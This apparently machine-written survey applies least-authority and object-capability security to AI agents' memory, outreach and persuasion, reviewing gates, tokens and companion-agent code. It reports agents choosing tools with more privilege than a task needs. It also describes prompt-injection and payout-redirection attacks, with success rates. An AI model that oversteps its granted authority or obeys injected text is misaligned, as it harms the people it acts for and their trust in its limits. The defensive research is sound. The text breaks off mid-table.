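# Least-authority design for AI agents' memory, outreach and persuasion

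## Least authority and object capabilities

Least-authority design is an approach to computer security that gives each program only the access its task needs and enforces that limit from outside the program. The ideas behind it come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which stored many people's files on one machine. Engineers developed these ideas for files, memory and network connections, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. These agents can also remember people, contact them and try to persuade them, but no settled literature covers similar limits on those three abilities.

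### Least privilege and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the tutorial's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager. Granting fewer privileges limits the damage from an accident and shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

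Later agent designs rely heavily on two more of the eight principles. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. It makes the remembered result of an earlier check suspect, because the authority may have changed since. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a listed condition allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder defend this default on the grounds that an error in a list of permitted uses tends to block something legitimate, which someone soon notices, while an error in a list of forbidden uses tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

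Ordinary operating systems fall far short of least privilege. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. But it runs with all of its user's permissions, so it could search the user's email and sell what it found without exploiting a bug or breaking any of the system's rules.

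Capabilities are one way to grant less authority. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in their design for a hypothetical supervisor program on a computer running several jobs at once. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that a program presents to prove its right to use the object the ticket names. A capability system gives each program a list of the things it may use, whereas the more familiar access control list is attached to a file and lists the users who may open it. The two kinds of list can record the same permissions at any one moment, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they still produce different systems. An entry in a program's list can both identify a file and carry the right to open it, while an entry in a file's list identifies a user, so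 the program has to name the file by some other means.

In machine-learning writing, "capability" also means what a model is skilled enough to do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses in its introduction, where reusable skills extend an agent's capabilities and capabilities are also a security mechanism known from operating systems. Using "ability" for skill helps avoid confusion between the two. They vary independently, so a simple script may hold the capability to a payroll file while a highly skilled model holds no capabilities at all.

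### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

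No component had broken a rule. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own licence and its user's rights. But some applications soon needed more than two options, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. By then the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

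Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not keep them apart. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. Capabilities prevent this. The compiler holds one capability to the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability to the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

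Miller and Shapiro find the same weakness in an everyday Unix command for copying a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, passes `cp` the two file names as strings. To open the files, `cp` must look up those names among all the user's files, so it needs the right to read and write any file the user might have named. The least authority that `cp` can work with is therefore the user's entire authority over files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` also copies the file, but the shell opens both files first and gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files that only this process can use. Those two references are all `cat` needs. Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full rights because Unix supports both styles, but a system that didn't let programs open files by name could run `cat` with the two references alone.

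Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open when a suitable person walks up. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't rule them out, because a program that tries every key on its ring until one fits is still easy to misuse.

### The object-capability model

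In the object-capability model, a system consists of objects, each of which combines code with stored references to other objects. A reference identifies an object and gives its holder both permission to use it and the means to do so. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references, and those messages may carry further references. The language or operating system has to prevent objects from bypassing this restriction. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists forged pointers, direct access to another object's private state, and changeable global variables as ways to bypass it. C++ doesn't prevent forged pointers, since a programmer can turn an integer into a pointer.

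Under these rules one can list every way in which an object, Bob, comes to hold a reference to another object, Carol. (The human names are a convention of the field. Alice, Bob and Carol are programs.)

- Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to her.
- Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob and endows him with it from the start.
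- Alice holds references to both and introduces them, by sending Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

Miller summarizes the list as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them, they can never gain any, because no object can introduce one group to the other. Alice also needs a reference to Bob before she can give him anything, so a designer who distrusts Bob can withhold that reference from her. Miller and colleagues use this condition to answer the common complaint that capabilities spread from program to program without control.

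A plain reference gives permanent, full use of its object. When Alice wants to grant Bob less, she creates an intermediary that holds the reference to Carol and passes on only certain messages, then gives Bob a reference to the intermediary. For example, a read-only file is an object that responds only to reads. Deriving a weaker grant from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation, and it works in only one direction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule from capability theory to AI agents, so that a holder can derive a weaker capability to delegate, "but never a stronger one".

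Revocation, which withdraws a grant so that later uses fail, also works through an intermediary. In a pattern Redell described in 1974, Alice makes two small objects, a caretaker and a revoker, that share a variable pointing to Carol. The caretaker forwards each message it receives to whatever the variable points to, and the revoker sets the variable to nothing. Alice gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the revoker. Bob can use the caretaker as though it were Carol, and can pass it on to a fourth program, Ted. When Alice invokes the revoker, Bob and Ted lose access to Carol at the same time because both depend on the same caretaker.

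The caretaker protects Alice only if Carol never gives out a direct reference to herself. Miller describes a membrane for cases where Alice cannot count on that. The membrane wraps every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in its own caretaker, and one switch controls all of them. Plain data passes through unwrapped because it conveys "irrevocable knowledge". Once the switch is off, Bob can get nothing further from Carol, but he keeps what he has already learned.

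### Permission and authority

Several researchers have claimed that capability systems cannot revoke access. Miller and Shapiro attribute the disagreement to earlier analyses that conflated permission with authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the things it has access to. Authority is all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs it can interact with. Suppose Alice may read the Unix file `/etc/passwd` but Bob may not. If Alice may send messages to Bob, and her code sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without ever having had permission. His authority depends partly on Alice's behavior, so rewriting her code to stop sending the copies would remove it without changing any permissions.

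The caretaker produces the opposite case. Bob had permission to use the caretaker, never Carol herself, and he keeps that permission after Alice cuts him off. A record of permissions is therefore the same before and after the revocation, although Bob has lost his authority over Carol. If Carol is compromised before the revocation, a security officer who checks permissions to see who can reach her gets a list that omits Bob, because Alice followed good practice and gave him the caretaker instead of direct access. Miller and Shapiro add that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Least authority, the stricter reading, is the rule that a program should have no more authority than its task needs.

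Authority is harder to measure than permission, because it depends on the future behaviour of every program along the path. Miller therefore bounds it from above. Let CP be the access that current permissions allow directly, and EA the access, direct or indirect, that programs will eventually have. Let TA be everything that the pattern of permissions alone cannot exclude, and let BA be what remains of TA after one takes account of the known behaviour of some trusted programs, such as a caretaker. Then

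CP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An unwanted access that lies outside TA or BA also lies outside EA, so the designer can rule it out. TA is easy to compute, but it is based on the assumption that any program might do anything its permissions allow, so a designer who uses it will reject many harmless arrangements. Using BA means rejecting fewer, but someone has to understand some of the code. Checking CP is not enough to rule an access out, because an access missing from CP can still come about through an intermediary.

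The guarantees depend on how Miller and Shapiro's model treats data and covert channels. In the model, access to data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", so a program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is somebody's private key. An email address is also data. A system can withhold the means of sending a message, but it cannot take the address back from a program that has learned or guessed it. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, which carry information through something not built for communication, such as a program's response time or disk use. Their results concern overt causation, meaning messages sent along references, so they do not cover a program that leaks a secret through its timing.

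### Agents and limits outside the model

An LLM agent combines a large language model with a loop, a set of tools and stored state. The loop is ordinary code that sends the model its instructions and the record of the task so far, reads the model's output, and repeats. Tools are functions that the loop can run, for example to search a mailbox or make a payment. The stored state includes the conversation and any files or databases that last into later sessions. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives arguments such as an amount and an account number, the loop runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Many agents reach their tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

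A model receives both instructions and data as text, so an email or web page can contain a passage that an attacker wrote to pass for an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It puts an agent holding its user's credentials in the position of Hardy's compiler, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to direct it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and would limit its authority to what every member of the chain holds.

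Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three agent-building toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Each lets a developer choose which tools the model can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. ("Capability" here means a tool the model may call, not an unforgeable reference.) By default, none of them checks the argument values of each call against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the ordinary code carried it out against a mock merchant system. A checker named ScopeGate, which compared the account with the operator's list of verified accounts, refused the identical call.

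ScopeGate stopped all 48 evasions in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. An earlier prototype accepted a payment amount of "not a number" because it checked the amount with a simple greater-than comparison. Code that enforces limits can have bugs too, so Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep such mechanisms small applies to it.

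One reason to put the limit outside the model is that models can be fooled. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sweep of 27 models in which twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, and some flagship models made none. But a low failure rate is not a limit, because a new attack can raise it. The other reason is that if the model wrote or widened its own permissions, the text that corrupted a call could also corrupt the permission, so the policy has to come from a source that no model output can reach. In Miller's terms, it is sensible to assume that the model might do anything its permissions allow, and to reserve close study of behaviour for the gate, which is the code outside the model that checks every use of a power and can refuse it.

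Odersky and colleagues use a compiler as the gate, so that it checks a whole program before it runs instead of inspecting calls one at a time. Their agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala 3, in which capabilities are ordinary variables and the type system tracks which code uses them. Confidential documents arrive in a wrapper, and the agent may process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and so cannot write a file or open a connection. The compiler rejects any program that would leak the contents. In their experiments, agents wrote code in this style with no significant loss in task performance. Hostile text can still influence such an agent, but the compiler keeps the agent from acting outside its capabilities.

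### AGENTCAP, a current token design

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a gate that issues a short-lived token for each tool call it approves. The agent proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine checks the proposal against rules the developer wrote, and signs a token with thirteen fields if every check succeeds. A separate gateway verifies the token and only then forwards the call to the tool.

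| Symbol | Content |
|---|---|
| *j* | identifier of the token |
| *u* | agent that may use it |
| *a* | action, such as "write" |
| *r* | resource, such as bank transfers |
| *i* | declared intent |
| *s* | session |
| θ | agent's trust score when the engine issued the token |
| *q* | time of issue |
| *e* | expiry |
| *b* | budget, the number of calls allowed |
| *P* | capabilities the agent must already hold |
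| *G* | groups of capabilities it may not hold together |
| ρ | reference to the audit record of the decision |

A sample rule for sending money accepts two intents, paying a bill and sending a payment. The agent must already hold the capability to check the balance, and its trust score must be at least 0.8. The resulting token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The declared intent ties the token to one of the purposes the developer approved in advance, but it is not evidence of good behaviour because the model supplies it.

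The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each denial or other anomaly cuts it by 30%, and each normal outcome restores 1% of the remaining distance to 1. After three anomalies the score is 0.274, and AGENTCAP revokes everything the agent holds. These defaults are harsh when combined with the sample rule because, by the same arithmetic, a single denial would shut the agent out of payments until 79 normal outcomes had brought the score back to 0.8.

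An agent may delegate part of what it holds to another agent in the same session. Writing *d* for the number of further delegations a token allows, and marking the child's values with a prime, the rule requires

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

A child token allows the same action on the same resource as its parent. Its budget is no larger, it expires no later, and it has fewer delegations left (*d*). For example, if a supervisor's token allows five reads of one customer's record in the next minute, with *d* = 2, the supervisor can give a worker up to five reads of that record within the same minute, with *d* = 1. The worker can delegate once more, with *d* = 0, and the recipient cannot delegate further. At each call, the gateway checks the whole chain back to the token that the policy engine signed, so revoking any token in the chain blocks the call.

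The rule requires the resource to stay identical, so a supervisor with access to a whole folder cannot pass on access to a single file in it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a more flexible scheme, in which a child grant can narrow any dimension of its parent, including the purpose, the operations and the destinations data may reach. The rule's budget condition also applies to each child separately, so on its own it would let the supervisor give five reads to each of two workers.

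AGENTCAP's tokens are not object references in Miller's sense either. The model names a payee as a string, and the right to pay comes from elsewhere. The same separation of naming from authorizing let the Tymshare compiler overwrite its billing file. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compensate by checking a value's provenance, or where it came from. The developer marks the payee as a protected argument, and the gate rejects any payee supported only by untrusted text, such as a retrieved document. A payee who also appears in the user's request passes this check.

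They tested the system on two standard collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that agents completed was 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points lower with the defence than without it. Each figure comes from a single run against attackers who did not adapt to the defence, so the zeros are encouraging but not conclusive.

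Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o exploited policy gaps that a developer can close, such as an argument not marked as protected or a field not labelled untrusted. The rest targeted only the text of the agent's reply, which the gate can't block because a reply involves no tool call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave provenance tracking for memory that lasts between sessions to future work.

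## Listing an agent's social powers and deciding where to enforce each limit

A list of an agent's tools shows little of what the agent can do to people. A single messaging tool lets the agent choose whom to contact, when, and what to say, and a single memory search may return a preferred appointment time or a remark someone made in distress. To limit an agent's social powers (its memory of people, outreach to them and persuasion of them), a designer first has to divide those powers into permissions small enough to grant or withhold separately.

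A hypothetical clinic uses an agent to serve 2,000 patients, with 40 appointments a day. The agent remembers preferences, such as a morning slot or a text instead of a call, sends reminders, and encourages people to attend. At most 40 patients have an appointment on any one day, so an agent that can text all 2,000 can reach at least fifty times as many people as that day's reminders require.

The clinic is the agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The patients are recipients, and most of them had no say in setting the agent up. In their review of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish these two roles. They count sending a message as a social action because it changes somebody else's surroundings. They argue that people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything need their own channels for notice,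 objection and remedy.

### Dividing memory, outreach and persuasion

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege for agents at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the call may contain (including its recipient), how much data comes back to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. A clinic that works only at the first level can decide whether its agent has a memory and a messaging tool, and nothing finer. The other levels let it divide the social powers into eight grants:

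- **Storing** means writing down what a patient said or did, such as asking for morning slots.
- **Inferring** means concluding something the patient never said, for instance that she misses appointments because she fears bad news.
- **Recalling** means bringing a stored item back into the model's input.
- **Disclosing** means passing an item on to anyone, including a relative who answers the patient's phone.
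- **Waking unprompted** means running when nobody has written to the agent.
- **Choosing a recipient** means picking which patient to contact.
- **Sending** means delivering the message.
- **Arguing for an outcome** means giving the patient reasons to attend, or putting pressure on her.

For an ordinary patient reminder, the agent needs to wake, choose a recipient, recall one preference and send the message. It doesn't need a theory of why the patient missed her last visit, but a clinic that grants "memory" as a single power also lets the agent keep one.

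The power to wake can be divided further. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes a system that speaks first from one that makes a proactive decision. When a timer set by the user goes off, the system speaks first but decides nothing, because the rule has already fixed the trigger. A job that runs at five o'clock for tomorrow's patients works the same way. An agent that judges tonight to be a good moment to write to an anxious patient is making a proactive decision. The clinic can allow the scheduled job without allowing the agent to make decisions of that kind.

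### Durable memory and durable permission

Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence in agents. Interaction persistence keeps the state of a conversation from one turn to the next, and task persistence lets work pause and resume, as when a rebooking waits for a patient's answer. Episodic memory stores observations across encounters, while skill persistence preserves procedures the agent has learned. Environmental persistence means the world stays changed, or keeps changing, while the agent isn't observing it. Authority persistence means the agent keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction ends.

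Zhu and Cai warn that durable permission carries a different kind of risk from durable memory. An agent that runs on a schedule and keeps its right to act may encounter changed policies, outdated assumptions or people whom nobody considered when granting permission. They would attach renewal conditions, spending limits, checkpoints and audit records to any such permission, along with a way to revoke it. They also find much stronger public evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes than that agents can manage obligations over weeks or months.

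In the clinic, the agent's memory of a patient and its permission to text her often need to end at different times. When a patient moves away, the clinic may have to keep her record, but the agent has no further reason to text her. If a patient asks for no more texts, the permission should end at once, and her refusal should stay on file for as long as the agent runs. If one profile holds both the memories and the permission, deleting the agent's memories of a patient can also delete her refusal and cause the agent to text her again.

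*Proactive Service Agents* keeps a ledger of permissions separate from the agent's beliefs about the user. Any feedback may update the beliefs, but the ledger may change only after verified consent, a change of scope or a revocation. A patient's warm reply to a reminder can therefore make the agent more confident that she welcomes messages, but it doesn't expand what the agent is allowed to send her.

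Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent hold a small baseline of authority and obtain anything further on a lease that expires automatically. They have not built the system. Expiry suits permissions because nobody has to remember to withdraw them. It does less for memory, because the model retains what it has read even after its authority to read it expires. Their design therefore marks a session with the security-relevant properties of everything the agent has held, and keeps the marks until the session ends and the system discards its context. The marks can't follow data that the agent has passed to an unrelated principal.

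### Four questions for each power

Object capabilities work well for files because of four features, and for each one, a designer can ask whether a given social power shares it.

Four questions help determine whether a gate can enforce a limit on a power. The first is whether a request can identify what it covers, such as a record, a patient or an hour, because the gate has to compare the request with a policy. The second is whether every use passes through the same gate, since the policy doesn't cover any other route. The third is whether the grant can be narrowed, for example to one patient's record instead of the whole list. The fourth is whether the grant can be revoked so that later uses fail.

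The answers below assume that the clinic keeps all of the agent's memory behind one memory service and sends all of the agent's messages through one outbound channel. They come from reasoning about the design and have not been tested on a working system.

| Power | Can the thing be named? | Does every use pass one gate? | Can the grant be narrowed? | Can it be revoked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Yes, as a patient and a field | Yes, at the memory service | Yes, to listed fields | Yes for new entries; old ones need deleting |
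| Inferring | Only once the agent writes the conclusion down | No, it happens inside the model | Only by limiting what the model reads and may save | No, short of discarding the context |
| Recalling | Yes, as a patient and a field | Yes, at the memory service | Yes, to one patient and one task | Yes for later reads; the current context keeps what it holds |
| Disclosing | In part: a record has a name, a paraphrase of it has none | In part: every message passes, but a gate may miss the fact inside it | Yes, by keeping the fact out of the model's input | No, once someone has learned the fact |
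| Waking unprompted | Yes, as a timer or an event | Yes, at the scheduler | Yes, to set hours | Yes |
| Choosing a recipient | Yes, as a patient identifier | Yes, if the tool accepts nothing else | Yes, to tomorrow's patients | Yes |
| Sending | Yes, as a message on a channel | Yes, at the outbound channel | Yes, by number and hour | Yes, until the message leaves |
| Arguing for an outcome | The outcome can, the argument can't | No, a gate handles the message and not the argument in it | Roughly, by topic or fixed wording | Only for future messages |

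Outreach is the easiest power to limit in software because it involves times, people and messages, which ordinary software already handles by name. Storing and recalling are nearly as easy. Inferring, disclosing and arguing are harder because they take place in text, where no tool call marks when they happen. A gate can control what the model reads beforehand and what it saves or sends afterwards. Persuasion is the hardest to limit, since the same sentence may inform one patient and pressure another.

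The favourable answers also depend on how the clinic builds the system. A messaging tool that accepts a typed phone number lets the model choose recipients who are not patients. A general command line may give the model a second route to both the memory files and the network, in which case none of the "one gate" answers is correct.

### Withholding a power or gating it

A designer can enforce a limit in four ways: by withholding the power, checking each use in code, writing an instruction in the prompt, or relying on a disposition the model acquired in training.

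Withholding a credential is the firmest way to limit an agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential the system never received, however well the agent reasons or evades. Organisations used to grant permissions by job role because they could not issue new ones to an employee for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The clinic's five o'clock job could start with identifiers for tomorrow's patients only.

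Some limits depend on circumstances that change during a task, so withholding a power from the agent can't enforce them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that access control removes whole kinds of action unconditionally, so a rule that depends on earlier steps needs a check while the agent runs. One such rule is "No second reminder to the same patient today." *Proactive AI* (2026) likewise calls for an external policy to set quiet hours and rate limits for unprompted contact, and for users to be able to revoke pending contacts.

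Many agents lack a gate of this kind, including those built with the default settings of the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited. When the model proposes a call, LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way and uses its schema to describe the shape of the arguments. A schema can establish that a phone number has the right number of digits, but not that the clinic may text it. The Stripe Agent Toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, then forwards the amount and customer that the model chose.

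ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate, applies its checks in a fixed order. It first refuses any tool that the policy omits, then any argument whose value is not on the operator's list, then any payment outside the allowed range. Some actions also require a trusted key that prevents the same action from running twice. Any error counts as a refusal. In tests, the gate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested it mainly on payments, but a messaging gate could use the same order, with patient identifiers in place of account numbers. The duplicate check would stop a malfunctioning agent from sending the same reminder repeatedly. ScopeGate does not constrain the text an agent returns to its user, so it does not limit what the agent discloses or argues in conversation.

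A gate may even help the agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks that compare a proposed call with the database before the call runs. The checks raised the task completion rate on a benchmark that judged the final state of the data, because some blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data beyond recovery.

The agent must not be able to skip or alter the check that enforces a limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contrasts voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the policy check and may omit the call, with enforced compliance, in which no action runs without the check. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined the popular open-source agents OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes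 incoming text, so no boundary protects the check from an attacker who takes over that code. Some agents of this type can also rewrite their own code.

A person can also act as the gate, but their attention may fade. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but a receptionist who confirms 40 reminders every day has little reason to keep reading them carefully.

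### Instructions in the prompt

Written instructions are easy to write, and they can express things that code can't check, such as "be kind about missed appointments". The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep their identity, preferences and security guidance in text files that the system adds to the model's prompt. Only the model applies that guidance, so later text in the same context can override it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a prompt as shifting the probability of each course of action without preventing any of them.

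In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in more than 98% of threatening episodes when it had no policy. With the policy in its prompt, the rate was 14.8% in familiar domains and 13.2% in unfamiliar ones. A separately trained guard that examined each proposed call reduced the rate to about 8% in both. The guard sits outside the agent, but it is also a model and made its own errors.

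Instructions work less well when the model lacks the facts needed to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put an organisation's general rules in the prompt but withheld details about the people and records involved. Human reviewers counted violations in 286 of 300 risky cases without the rules and in 122 of 300 with them. The clinic would have the same problem if it told its agent never to text patients who had opted out but kept the opt-out list in a database the model could not see, whereas a gate could check the list directly.

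### How agents choose among the tools they have

An agent often has two tools that could both do the job, and a gate that allows both does not affect which one it picks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured these choices in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools that could complete it. Three of the tools carried more privilege than the task needed, for example because they exposed extra data or bypassed an approval step. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection, to imitate ordinary faults. The agents had five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the lower-privilege ones.

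Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors prompted much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Two of the five kinds of risk in the study bear directly on memory and standing permissions: exposing more data than necessary, and making a lasting change when a temporary one would do. Depending on the model, the rate of over-privileged choices ranged from 1.0% to 54.5% for the first and from 6.6% to 52.7% for the second. In healthcare scenarios, it ranged from 1.5% to 64.6%. The tools were simulated, and newer models may choose differently, but the spread is wide enough that a clinic could not assume a model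 has good judgement just because it is in general use.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, a safety-training method. Ministral-8B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less willing to do harm, yet its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. This made the model usefully less inclined to overreach, but it still did so in more than a quarter of scenarios.

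Instructing agents to use the least privilege also helped, though part of the benefit came from delaying escalation. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models to test this instruction and a label on each tool showing its privilege level. With neither, Qwen3.5-397B escalated before trying every lower-privilege tool in 38.4% of scenarios. Labels alone reduced this to 19.1%, the instruction alone to 9.9%, and the two together to 2.9%.

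But those figures count only early escalation. Every lower-privilege tool worked on a second attempt, so an agent that tried all three once and then escalated still used power it did not need. By the broader count, Qwen3.5-397B used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 77.2% of scenarios with no intervention and in 39.3% with both interventions. In one scenario about publishing an article, the model escalated after one error when it had no intervention. With labels, it tried all three lower-privilege tools and then escalated. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

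The surest way to limit an agent's social powers is to withhold any tool that exceeds the limit. If the clinic's agent can text tomorrow's patients but has no tool for texting the whole list, it can't resort to texting everyone when a message fails.

### What developers of companion agents built

Companion agents exercise nearly all the social powers at once, and their developers have already had to decide where to enforce each limit. For *A Life of Its Own* (November 2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen examined twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. Four of the projects present the agent as a friend, partner or character, four present it as an assistant, and one, Letta Code, serves both purposes. The other three are components that add memory or scheduled activity to other agents. The researchers read the code, prompts and documentation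 but did not run any of the systems, so their findings concern what developers configured, and an agent might depart from its prompts in use.

#### What the agents stored

The companions and assistants have similar memory mechanisms but often store different information. GAIA, an assistant, instructs its model to treat the user's statements as evidence and exclude the assistant's claims, so that guesses are not recorded as facts. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user's emotional triggers and habits and of how the relationship has developed. Psycheros, another companion, instructs its model to select memories for their emotional tone and their significance to the relationship.

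Storing and inferring can be treated as separate permissions. GAIA's instructions allow storing but discourage inferring, while Miru allows both. The division between assistants and companions is not strict. In one of its processing modes, the companion N.E.K.O excludes stretches of conversation that contain no user message, and the assistant Sentient records facts about health and relationships. Users can't tell from a familiar reply whether it is based on something they said or something the model inferred.

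The systems also handled deletion differently. Leon, an assistant, marks a record as deleted and removes it only after a retention period. GAIA and the companion pulse keep outdated facts alongside their replacements. The Ombre-Brain component archives memories as they fade, using a score that includes emotional intensity, so a painful moment may last longer than a detail the user wanted kept.

#### What ran while the user was away

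Several systems use a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model when nobody has written. On each heartbeat, pulse lets its model choose between exploration, creation, outreach and rest. Even when the model rests, pulse saves a short note about the interval and includes it in later heartbeats, so periods without messages become part of the companion's history. Miru's prompt suggests that a user's silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness.

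Assistants mostly use the time when the user is away for maintenance. Sentient reconciles duplicate records, resolves contradictions and may refresh its model of the user. OpenClaw has an optional job that turns recent memories into durable ones without notifying anyone. A user may therefore return to an agent that treats her differently and not be told what changed.

Storing and recalling need separate grants because a component can store records without recalling them. The add-on dylan-heartbeat can write diary entries when it wakes, but Feng and colleagues found no code that returns them to the model, so the diary does not affect later conversation. In pulse and Sentient, stored records do re-enter the prompt.

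#### Who decided on sending

In some projects, the model could propose a message and ordinary code could stop it. Miru checks whether the user has been active recently, Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt tells a background run that started by mistake to stop without notifying the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that enforces this.

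By default, dylan-heartbeat sends messages. Its model has to produce a specific no-action marker to stay silent, and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone without review. An unwanted message during quiet hours would suggest a bug in Sentient, but in dylan-heartbeat it may mean that the program worked as its developer intended.

The reasons for contact also differed. GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, and Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth the interruption. Miru treats a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. A user can easily dismiss a useless reminder, but Feng and colleagues suggest that declining a "thinking of you" message may feel like rejecting the agent.

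#### What a refusal became

The same "no" led to quite different results:

| Project | What happens after the user declines | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | The next invitation to play a game waits longer | Code |
| Leon | Similar suggestions come less often and after longer waits | A model's judgement that the reply was a refusal, then code |
| GAIA | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model following its instructions |
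| Miru | The response enters the agent's record of the relationship | The model's later use of that record |

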